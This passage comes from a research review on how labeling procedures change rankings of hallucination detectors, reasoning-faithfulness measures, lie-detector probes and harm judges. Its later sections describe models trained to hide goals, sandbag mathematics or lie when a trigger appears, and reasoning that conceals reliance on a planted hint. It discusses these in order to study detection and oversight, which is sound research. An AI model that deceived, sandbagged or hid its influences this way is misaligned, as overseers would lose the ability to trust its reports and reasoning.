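The two experiments had different results on whether length is useful for detecting hallucinations. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length was still clearly better than guessing under the judge's labels, and for Mistral on TriviaQA only semantic entropy beat it. The paper argues that false answers really are longer, because a model that makes one mistake tends to add more claims to support it. However, a judge that wrongly rejects some long answers would produce the same pattern, and the AUROCs alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

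### Cutoffs

Part of the trouble with word overlap comes from the cutoff that turns a continuous score into a label. With a one-word reference, a correct answer passes the usual cutoff of 0.3 only if it has at most five words. The limit rises to 18 words at a cutoff of 0.1 and 65 at 0.03. But with lower cutoffs, a long false answer can pass by sharing one or two ordinary words with a longer reference.

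Santilli and colleagues found that the agreement of ROUGE-L F1 and one embedding metric with human labels depended heavily on the cutoff. The best cutoff varied with the question set and the wordiness of the answers. Some published cutoffs gave nearly every answer the same label, so their agreement with humans was no better than chance. ROUGE-L recall was much less sensitive to the cutoff because it ignores the length of the answer, but a model can pass by listing several candidate answers.

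In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested every ROUGE-L cutoff from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01, against a human annotator's labels for 900 answers from three models. The best cutoffs for the three models were 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03, far below the usual 0.3, and the lowest was for the model with the longest answers. Even at these cutoffs, Cohen's kappa with the human labels was only 0.40 to 0.48. A better cutoff therefore helps, but word overlap still isn't a good measure of truth.

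As a continuous score, ROUGE-L compares well with its alternatives. *The Illusion of Progress* measured how well five automatic metrics separated the answers the judge accepted from those it rejected. When the prompts contained no examples, ROUGE-L had the highest AUROC for both models (0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral), ahead of BERTScore and three others. Replacing ROUGE with a newer similarity metric would therefore not have brought the labels closer to the judge's.

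Researchers can also make a method look better than it is, even by accident, through their choice of metric and cutoff. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the label source and settings that gave each detector its best result. Detectors often scored much higher than under the standard choice, including some crude baselines such as answer length. On SQuAD and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, they also found that detector rankings fell mainly into two groups, those based on LLM judges and those based on word overlap.

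### When every detector scores near chance

Poor labels can also hide all differences between detectors. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two small models, using 200 questions from TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common misconceptions. The labeler compared the words of each answer with the options from the multiple-choice version of the question. All eight AUROCs fell between 0.46 and 0.59, and seven of the eight confidence intervals included 0.5. On TriviaQA, with a different labeler, the same detectors scored between 0.69 and 0.89.

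Mittal and Mittal blame the labeler, with good reason. It marked about 60% of the answers correct, while published results for models of this size are below 30%. But marking that many wrong answers correct would not produce the result by itself. Suppose that 30% of the answers are right, and that the labeler marks all of them correct, plus enough wrong ones to reach 60%. Half of the answers marked correct are then wrong. If these errors are unrelated to the detector, the shrinkage formula with a = 0 and b = 0.5 turns a true AUROC of 0.80 into 0.65, still well above chance. Either the labeler also marks many right answers incorrect, or the detectors are weaker on TruthfulQA.

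The second possibility is quite plausible. Semantic entropy and similar methods detect inconsistency, and a model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it consistently. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detectors on a different version of TruthfulQA, labeled using prepared pairs of true and false answers. On a much larger model, a detector based on inconsistency between samples scored only 0.56, and one based on token probabilities scored 0.51. Relabeling the small models' answers would show how much of the problem is due to the labeler. Mittal and Mittal plan to do this with an LLM judge but have not yet reported results.

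They also report that the detectors' ranking on TriviaQA nearly inverts between the two models, with a tau of −0.67. This comparison changes the model and keeps the labeling procedure fixed, so it is not evidence about the effect of labels. It is also very noisy, because one model got only 12 of the 200 questions right and the other got 5.

Four of the six benchmarks in *PARALLAX* put the answer text in the prompt, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording. The paper is mainly about this flaw, which better labels would not fix. On HaluEval, one of the four, a simple comparison of word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.98 without any access to the model. A classifier trained on hidden states scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. Most of the 22 detectors were close to chance on benchmarks without this flaw.

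The remaining two benchmarks use freely written responses. The same type of classifier scored 0.47 on RAGTruth, which human experts labeled, and 0.91 on HaluBench, which an LLM judge labeled. The responses also differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The word-frequency baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, which suggests that differences in wording revealed some of the labels there too. The RAGTruth figures need some caution because in the paper's text every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, while the results table contains scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

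### Human checks of the judge

Both *The Illusion of Progress* and Santilli and colleagues used a small human-labeled sample to choose between label sources, then relied on the better source's ranking of the detectors. Neither ranked the detectors on human labels.

In *The Illusion of Progress*, three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, which the researchers chose to include many conflicts between ROUGE and the judge. The judge had a precision of 0.736 and ROUGE had a precision of 0.401, where precision is the share of answers labeled as hallucinations that humans also considered wrong. Both had a recall of 0.957. The paper's discussion of these results credits ROUGE with high precision, but its table and abstract show the opposite. The published figures, including agreement scores of 0.723 and 0.142, match these counts:

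| | Humans: wrong (70 answers) | Humans: right (130 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 67 | 24 |
| ROUGE: hallucination | 67 | 100 |

ROUGE labeled 100 of the 130 correct answers as incorrect, while the judge mislabeled 24. This is strong evidence that the judge was the better labeler on answers where the two conflicted. It is weaker evidence about their general accuracy, because the sample overrepresents conflicts and comes from a setting in which ROUGE accepted only a fifth as many answers as the judge. The judge's 24 errors could still make a ranking of detectors wrong if those answers were mostly long.

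Santilli and colleagues had four people rate each of 450 answers from one model. The LLM judge and AlignScore agreed most closely with these ratings, followed by ROUGE-L recall when it required the answer to contain the whole reference. These three label sources also ranked the detectors more consistently than the others did. This could be because their remaining errors were mostly unrelated to the detectors, but a shared bias could also make them agree.

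ROUGE ranks eRank above semantic entropy and the LLM judge reverses that order, but the judge is probably right. ROUGE makes many more errors, and they favor eRank because both the errors and eRank's scores depend on answer length. If the judge also rejects too many long answers, that should help eRank more than semantic entropy, which has a weaker link to length, so correcting the judge would increase semantic entropy's lead. Refusals, which the judge counts as hallucinations, can't explain the reversal for Mistral on NQ-Open, because only 72 of the 3,610 answers were refusals.

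It doesn't follow that judges always find the best detector. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, tested this by ranking seven detectors on human labels and then on automatic labels for the same answers. They used four models and three groups of 100 short questions, which gave 12 settings. The automatic labelers included word-overlap and embedding metrics at several cutoffs, as well as two LLM judges. Ilia and Aziz grouped the labelers by their F1 score against the human labels. Averaging their results over the settings gives the following ranks, where 1 is best and 7 is worst:

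| Labelers' F1 score | Average rank of the detector that is best on human labels | Average rank of the detector that is worst on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.7 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Below 0.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

With the least accurate labelers, the best detector ranked slightly below the worst one on average. In one setting, a detector with an AUROC of 0.67 on human labels averaged 0.96 on labels from this group. With the most accurate labelers, the best detector usually ranked at or near the top, but not always first.

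Ilia and Aziz conclude that labeling errors hurt the best detectors' scores the most. Some of this would happen with any imperfect labels. Random errors pull every AUROC toward 0.5, so the highest scores drop the most. A detector that ranks first on one set of labels also probably does so partly by chance, and will tend to do worse on another set. With only 100 answers per setting, a few changed labels can reorder detectors with similar scores. But chance and random errors can't explain a detector's AUROC rising from 0.67 to 0.96.

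Semantic entropy did not come first on human labels in any of the 12 settings, even though it ranked higher in every comparison under the judge in the earlier tables. Two of the seven detectors ask the model about its own confidence, and between them they came first in six settings. In two other settings, the best detector was the length-normalized probability of the answer, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity does. The judge-based results therefore support semantic entropy over eRank in particular settings, but they don't show that it is the best detector overall. Ilia and Aziz did not test eRank, Eigenscore or LogDet, so the reversal still hasn't been tested directly on human labels.

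Among labelers with F1 scores of about 0.8 to 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking of detectors much better than others. For one model on TriviaQA, ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1 was about as accurate as the two LLM judges, but its errors hurt different detectors. Its errors seemed to hurt the detector based on the model's stated confidence most, while those of a GPT-5.4-mini judge seemed to hurt the one based on the probability of the whole answer most. Validating a judge only on single answers would not show how its errors affect the ranking of detectors.

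Such validation is uncommon. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation, published between 2020 and early 2026, and found that 61 used automatic labels or did not identify a human source. Only 14 of the 61 compared their labels with human judgments.

### The judge's instructions

An LLM judge can also acquire the bias against long answers that makes ROUGE unreliable. Valjakka and colleagues gave seven judges two definitions of a hallucination. In one prompt, a hallucination was an answer that the reference did not support. In the other, it was an answer that contradicted the reference or contained a false claim, and true details that the reference did not mention were allowed. The human annotator had followed the second definition and could look facts up.

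With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of the 147 Mistral answers that the human considered correct, and its kappa was 0.02. With the second prompt, it rejected 40 of them, and its kappa rose to 0.62. On the other two models' answers, its kappa rose from 0.31 and 0.24 to 0.78 and 0.77. Claude Opus 4.7's kappa changed much less, from 0.69–0.74 to 0.71–0.76. Two capable models may therefore apply the same instruction very differently.

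Extra detail was the main cause of the false alarms. When the researchers removed elaborations from answers labeled with the first prompt, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A judge given this prompt would give an unfair advantage to detectors that flag long answers, as ROUGE does. Valjakka and colleagues did not rank detectors, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

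The judge in *The Illusion of Progress* was probably less prone to this error, because its prompt included an example of a correct answer with extra detail. The example names the actor who plays Iron Man and adds the character's real name and the film series. The judge still rejected 18% of the correct answers in the human check, and the paper does not report whether the rejected answers were longer than the rest.

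Human labels also depend on how a study defines hallucination. The raters for Santilli and colleagues compared each answer only with the reference, so they would accept a correct answer followed by an invented date if the date didn't contradict the reference. The annotator for Valjakka and colleagues would mark that answer as a hallucination. A judge could therefore agree closely with either study's human labels and still be wrong by the other's standard.

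### Long answers and detectors built on LLMs

These human checks all concern questions with short reference answers. When answers are long, length can be a legitimate sign of error. If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, and one false claim makes the whole answer a hallucination, then an answer with 20 independent claims is a hallucination 64% of the time, compared with 5% for an answer with one claim. A detector that counts words would do well even on perfect labels. The finding that length detects hallucinations poorly under good labels therefore may not carry over to essays or biographies.

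Judges also have less information when there is no reference answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested detectors on LongFact, whose prompts ask for long factual responses and come without reference answers. GPT-5 mini labeled the responses from its own knowledge. The human checks used short references, so they provide little evidence of how accurate such labels are.

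The same judge labeled the training and test data in that experiment, so a trained detector could score higher by learning the judge's mistakes. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) instead uses a Qwen model to label the training set and a Llama model to label the test set, although the two models may share some mistakes.

LLM labels are harder to trust when the detector is also a prompted LLM. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a plain LLM judge was competitive with specialized detectors on questions that come with source documents. If another LLM had supplied the labels in such a test, some of the judge's apparent skill could have been agreement between similar models. This could have happened in Ilia and Aziz's experiment, where one Llama model generated answers, produced confidence ratings and acted as a judge. Their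 averages combine its labels with those of other labelers, so they don't show whether it favored its own ratings.

Human labels can also understate the accuracy of LLM detectors. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) rechecked two sets of human-labeled summaries, using one GPT model and one Gemini model as detectors. Human adjudicators reviewed the cases where at least one model disagreed with the original label. They chose "hallucination" in 83% of these cases in one set and 73% in the other, and both models' accuracy rose under the new labels.

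Some of that improvement comes from the design. When both models disagreed with the original label, a new verdict could raise their scores but not lower them. Nobody checked the items where both models agreed with the label, though all three could have been wrong. If adjudicators also reviewed a random sample of the items without conflicts, the results would show how often that happens.

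## Deception and reasoning, where labels measure different things

Two labelers may disagree because one of them is wrong, in which case more careful labeling would show which ranking of oversight methods to trust. They may also disagree because they are measuring different properties. Each set of labels can then rank the methods accurately for the property it measures, so no ranking is correct until someone specifies which property they want to measure. Labels for deception often disagree in this way, and so do labels for whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted.

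### Whether reasoning admits to using a hint

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it to see what influenced the answer. This only works if the reasoning mentions the real influences. Researchers test this by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the reasoning of a model that follows the hint mentions it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same reasoning and got three different rankings of the models by how far an overseer can rely on their reasoning. These rankings compare models rather than detectors, but they depend on labels in the same way.

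Young gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that pointed to a specific wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. The classifiers then decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint:

- A pattern matcher searched for 38 patterns that match phrases such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline used the same patterns, then took the majority verdict of three LLM judges on the cases that the patterns missed. Its figure was 82.6%.
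- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. Its figure was 69.7%.

An invented example shows how the classifiers can disagree without either being wrong. A model is asked how much of an 80-gram radioactive sample is left after 15 days if its half-life is five days. It correctly answers 10 grams until the prompt includes a hint that a professor favors 20. Its reasoning then reads: "The professor suggests 20 grams, but I'll work it out myself. After five days there are 40 grams, and after five more there are 20. So the answer is 20."

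The pattern matcher counts this reasoning as an acknowledgment because it mentions the hint. But the reasoning presents the answer as the result of an independent calculation, which stops one step early. A judge looking for dependence, meaning that the model gives the hint as a reason for its answer, would find no acknowledgment. If the model had written "I get 10, but the professor probably knows better", both labels would have been positive.

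The right label depends on what the overseer needs. A label for mention is enough for an overseer who wants to know whether suspicious material reached the model, since any mention can prompt a closer look. An overseer who relies on the reasoning to explain the answer needs a label for dependence, and the invented example would mislead them.

The choice of labeling procedure changes the ranking a good deal. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.67, but with only 12 models the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Kendall's tau, calculated from the published rates, is 0.55. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order, and 11 of those involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. Chance is unlikely to explain why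 these two trade places, because each rate is based on about 1,000 cases or more, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate is 27 points higher than OLMo-3.1-32B's under the pipeline and 13 points lower under Sonnet.

Young attributes the disagreements to the difference between mention and dependence. That explanation makes a testable prediction. Reasoning that gives a hint as a reason must also mention it, so nearly all disagreements should be cases that the pipeline accepts and Sonnet rejects. The results by type of hint are mixed:

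| Type of hint | Only the pipeline found an acknowledgment | Only Sonnet found one | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests an answer) | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

Disagreements over sycophancy hints fit the prediction almost perfectly, but across all five hint types, 722 of the 2,768 disagreements (26%) are in the opposite direction. In one of Young's examples, the reasoning refers to an "expected format". Sonnet labels this as an implicit reference to a metadata hint, but the pipeline does not. Cases like this seem more likely to reflect labeling errors or a looser definition of a mention.

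The difference between the two constructs can explain only part of the change in ranking. A stricter standard would account for Qwen3.5-27B's fall, but it can't explain why OLMo-3.1-32B's rate rose. OLMo would have ranked sixth under Sonnet if its rate had stayed at 71.9%, so its further climb to third needs another explanation. Young had no human labels that could distinguish errors from differences in construct. The models' rates also pool all five types of hint, so a model that mostly follows sycophancy hints will lose more under Sonnet than one that mostly follows grader hints.

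### Four labels for a lie

Researchers who test lie detectors can choose from at least four labels: whether the prompt instructed the model to deceive, whether the statement is false, whether the model believed it was false, and whether a judge found the response deceptive. Suppose a car dealer's chatbot answers buyers who ask whether a used car has been in an accident, and its only information is the dealer's file.

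| What happens | Told to deceive | False | Believed false | Judged deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to hide accidents, it finds one in the file and denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Told to hide accidents, it finds none and correctly says there were none | Yes | No | No | No |
| With no such instruction, it says there were none because the file omits one | No | Yes | No | No |
| With no such instruction, it denies an accident that the file lists by mistake | No | No | Yes | Yes |
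| With no such instruction, it avoids mentioning a real accident by saying, truthfully, that the owner never filed an insurance claim | No | No | No | Yes |

The four columns all differ, though none contains an error. A detector that responds only to the model's belief gets an AUROC of 1 on the belief label and 0.58 on the instruction label. A detector that responds only to the instruction gets the reverse. Each detector is better at measuring its own construct, and more careful labeling would not change that.

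The judge's labels also depend on how deception is defined. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which tests models on software engineering tasks, counts a response as deceptive if it gives real help with a deceptive aim, such as concealing or distorting engineering information. If a user asks how to hide a failed test and the model gives accurate advice, the response counts as deceptive even though the model has not lied to the user.

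A model's beliefs are hard to define, partly because models play roles. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK that casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and calm expression. MASK's procedure would label this dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because it seemed to treat the prompt as a fiction exercise.

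A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. By contrast, a single request to stop role-playing almost always worked with the MASK roles. "I am Qwen" is therefore a lie if the label is based on what Gemini believes without the prompt, but perhaps an honest mistake if it is based on what Gemini believes with the prompt.

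*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant, even when the statement fits a role assigned by the prompt. The paper's reason is that users see the same false content whatever the model's motive. This definition is sensible for protecting users from falsehoods but less suited to finding scheming models, because a model playing a role and a model hiding a plan get the same label. Smith and colleagues want labels for strategic deception, which means trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. In their view, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably showing a learned reflex and would not qualify.

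### Lie detectors scored on a second label

Many lie detectors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. If two labels always agree on the training data, nobody can tell from that data which one a probe has learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a simple game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The answer the game calls for is therefore the same as the true bit with allies and the opposite with rivals.

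Jayabahu trained a probe on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. With rivals, the true bit and the answer that the game called for are opposite labels, so the probe's AUROCs on them must add up to 1. On a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to lie to every rival, the probe averaged 0.006 on the true bit and therefore 0.994 on the answer that the game called for. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that the model had stopped representing the truth.

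That second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt explicitly states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of the prompt. The result still shows that a very low score does not mean the information is gone. Training on allies also does not always produce an inverted probe. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on the true bit.

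Von Klinski and colleagues found the same ambiguity in published probes. They collected false answers from models playing roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and true answers to the same questions from the default assistant. When each answer follows its original prompt, a probe can succeed just by recognizing the role-play prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the role-play prompt. These are the AUROCs for five probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The last column is simple arithmetic and shows the scores if a lie instead means contradicting the role's beliefs:

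| What the probe was trained on | Original prompts | Same role-play prompt | Same prompt, lies defined by the role's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play with a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.176 |
| Paired true and dishonest answers to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.099 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.672 |
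| True and false facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.115 |

The top-ranked probe changes between the first two columns, where only the prompt differs and the answers and their labels stay the same, so this comparison tests what the probes track. The last column changes the labels, which reverses the ranking. When both answers come after the role-play prompt, each contradicts either the default assistant or the role, so switching the definition of deception flips every label.

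Many of the probes seem to track whether the model is following instructions. In another test, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer is in the wrong brackets, and the incorrect answer, 11, is in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on such items. The exception scored 0.956, but only 0.196 on the role-play answers with their original prompts.

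Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that included instructions to give wrong answers, and it scored at least 0.976 on every test with Llama. They caution that the probe may depend on other features they did not test. On the newer Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests designed to expose such shortcuts, including the one with brackets, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the role-play prompt.

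A detector can also look good on a judge's labels and useless on labels for falsehood. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely their own answers were to be true, and treated a low estimate as a sign of deception. For two models under pressure to mislead, this detector had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 against a judge's deception labels. The researchers also tested models that others had trained to answer falsely when a trigger, such as a female name, appeared. For one of these, a Qwen model, the AUROC was near chance because the model rated its false answers about as likely to be true as its correct ones. The detector therefore failed to identify falsehood, but if the label is whether the model contradicted its own belief, the model may not have been lying and the detector may have been right not to flag it. The models and questions also changed between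 the two tests, so the labels don't account for the whole difference.

### How far judges agree on deception

As with hallucinations, judges can apply the same written definition of deception differently. Asad and colleagues gave four LLM judges the same very detailed rubric and 600 responses. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.80 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 to 0.39 for GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

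The low figure comes mostly from a difference in strictness. The published statistics imply that GPT-5 Nano flagged about 300 responses and Gemini about 150, with roughly 165 flagged only by GPT-5 Nano and fewer than 20 only by Gemini. The disagreement over sycophancy hints was similarly lopsided and has the same two possible explanations. Gemini may require stronger evidence of intent, or GPT-5 Nano may often flag responses that aren't deceptive. Asad and colleagues point out that nobody has a true label for these responses.

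GPT-5 Nano supplied the labels for the main experiments, and a comparison with human annotators supports them, with an F1 score of 0.916 for deceptive responses. However, the comparison left out responses that the annotators called unclear, where different ideas of deception would matter most.

Agreement can be higher when the question is narrower. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested judges on 60 dialogues and gave the human annotators the policy facts they needed to recognize a lie. GPT-5.1 reached a kappa of 0.815 with the human consensus. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 met the study's standard of a kappa of at least 0.70 and no more than 15% false alarms among the lies they reported. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a GPT-4o judge and one human agreed on 86% of 50 responses, for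 a kappa of 0.72. With so few responses, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 76% to 94%. Neither check ranked lie detectors on both the human and the judge labels, so they don't show whether the remaining disagreements would change which detector looks best.

### Whether verified beliefs settle the matter

One response to these problems is to check what the model believes and use that as the label. This is better than assuming that a model lies whenever a prompt tells it to, and it can separate cases that no judge could distinguish by reading the text. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes are false, then applied one of them to two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. The denial is a lie for one model and true for the other, and the probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

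Every way of checking belief discards some cases. The simplest check is to ask the model the same question without any pressure to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five such answers to each question and dropped the question if the model's answer was factually wrong. On the remaining questions, the labels "false" and "believed false" coincide, so the test can't show which one a probe tracks. In one test, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a question only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten, whether or not it was right. This keeps questions the model consistently gets wrong but drops those it answers inconsistently, and a model may well lie about things it is unsure of.

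Hidden goals need a different check because a model trained to conceal a goal may deny it under any questioning. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models with hidden behaviors, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics or assuming that the user is female. They kept a response only if the model's reasoning clearly showed the belief that its answer denied. They also tested whether some of the beliefs carried over to new tasks, such as a French translation in which the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The newer of their two base models used the trained gender in 78% of these translations.

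Keeping only the lies where the model writes the relevant belief in its reasoning favors detectors that read the reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals the belief in 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40, while a probe catches 70% of each group. The judge catches more of the 60 lies that are kept (90% to 70%), but the probe catches more of the full 100 (70% to 54%).

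Cooney and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their own results. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses passed, so guessing scores 0.5. A judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. The other detectors did much worse there than on models that a prompt had told to lie:

| Detector | Told to lie by a prompt | Trained to lie, belief verified |
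|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The "did you lie?" probe moves from last to first among the three detectors. The label is only one possible cause, because the models and topics changed too. When Cooney and colleagues used prompts to produce the hidden gender belief, the other two detectors were near chance, so that kind of lie was hard for them to detect even in models without special training. The order also depends on the measure, since the two probes tie at 0.75 on the trained models by AUROC, which needs no threshold.

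Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the same trained models and one of their own, and got better results, with AUROCs above 0.90 on five of the eight. They used a much larger training set and kept only lies that a judge could recognize from the reasoning. Their probe did worst on the model that hides its mathematical ability, with an AUROC of 0.63. They argue that this model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone just asks about it, and the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behavior. Cooney and colleagues had considered the belief well established because the model reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

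If Hollinsworth and colleagues are right, the labels were wrong and the probe was working. But a researcher could excuse almost any missed lie this way, so their claim needs evidence that does not come from the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer some from activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's hidden states, but these are also tools for reading beliefs and need to be validated. Cooney and colleagues call the underlying problem circular. Proving that a model holds a belief it denies is already a form of lie detection, so a set of verified lies can contain only lies that some method can detect.

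## Safety interventions and the wording of the harm judge

Judging harm seems easier than judging deception because the labeler only has to read the response, not know what the model believed. Studies of safety interventions usually use one LLM judge with one fixed prompt. For example, *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) uses the same short prompt for six sets of harmful requests. The prompt describes the judge as "a strict safety evaluator" and defines a response as safe if it refuses, redirects or is too vague. Rewording the prompt creates a new labeling procedure, even if the judge and the definition of harm stay the same.

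### Twelve prompts for one judge

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the wording matters, using six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled every answer with each of 12 prompts. All 12 define a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behavior. Six tell the judge to check the response claim by claim and flag it if any claim is harmful, and the other six ask for one overall verdict. Half of each group also cast the judge as an experienced safety expert. Each of the four combinations comes in three wordings.

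The table shows the share of each model's answers that the judge labeled harmful. Each of the last two columns averages the published rates over six prompts.

| Model | Lowest of 12 prompts | Highest of 12 prompts | Average, claim by claim | Average, overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 22.7% | 29.8% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.9% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 11.2% | 17.1% |
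| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 2.8% | 0.4% |

Small changes in wording account for most of the variation. The judge flagged 20.3% of DeepSeek's answers when its system prompt read "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when it read "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric". The wording does not obviously explain why the second prompt is so much stricter.

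This can seriously distort comparisons across papers. Suppose a researcher takes DeepSeek's 37.5% from one paper as a baseline, then tests an intervention with the prompt that gives 13.3%. The harmful rate would appear to fall by 65% even if the intervention did nothing.

The ranking is much more stable when every model gets the same prompt. DeepSeek always has the highest rate and MiniMax always has the lowest or ties for it. The average Kendall's tau between two prompts is 0.89, so switching prompts typically changes the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. A stricter prompt raises most models' rates together, so their order changes less than the rates do.

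Zhang also reports that GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet reverse order in 83.6% of resamples. Each resample redraws the 400 requests at random, and it counts as a reversal if any two of the 12 prompts rank the two models in opposite orders. On the original requests, GLM-5 has the higher harm rate under nine prompts, Sonnet has the higher rate under two, and their rounded rates are equal under one. GPT-4.1 and Kimi reverse order in 55.8% of resamples, although GPT-4.1 doesn't have the higher rate under any of the 12 prompts on the original requests. A high reversal figure therefore shows that two models have similar rates under at least some prompts, but not that the prompts usually produce different orders.

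Zhang concludes that surface wording matters more than whether the judge works claim by claim. Wording does affect the rates more, but the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet seems to depend more on the judge's method. GLM-5's rate is on average 3.8 points higher than Sonnet's with the claim-by-claim prompts, but only 0.1 points higher with the overall prompts. Changing the wording mostly moves the two models' rates together, while switching from claim-by-claim to overall prompts raises Sonnet's rate by about 6 points and GLM-5's by about 2, and lowers MiniMax's. These unequal changes suggest differential error in at least one of the two methods.

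In a further experiment with three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74. Each judge had its own set of four prompts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompts. GLM-5 flagged 14.2% of answers on average, compared with 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax, but it also had the strictest prompts. Sonnet flagged an average of 17.0% with those same four prompts in the main experiment. GLM-5 was therefore more lenient than Sonnet on the same prompts, although Zhang describes GLM-5's rates as systematically higher.

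The study has no human labels, so nobody knows whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to DeepSeek's true rate. Each model answered each request only once, and another set of answers might change the order of models with similar rates. Sonnet also graded its own answers, so its position relative to GLM-5 may partly reflect self-preference.

There is some evidence that Sonnet can be a good judge. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used the same model with a different prompt and found a kappa of 0.86 with human labels for unsafe compliance. But that result validates Sonnet only with that prompt. The average kappa between labels from two of Zhang's prompts is only 0.62, so the labels from all of his prompts can't match the same human labels that closely.

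### Clear and borderline cases

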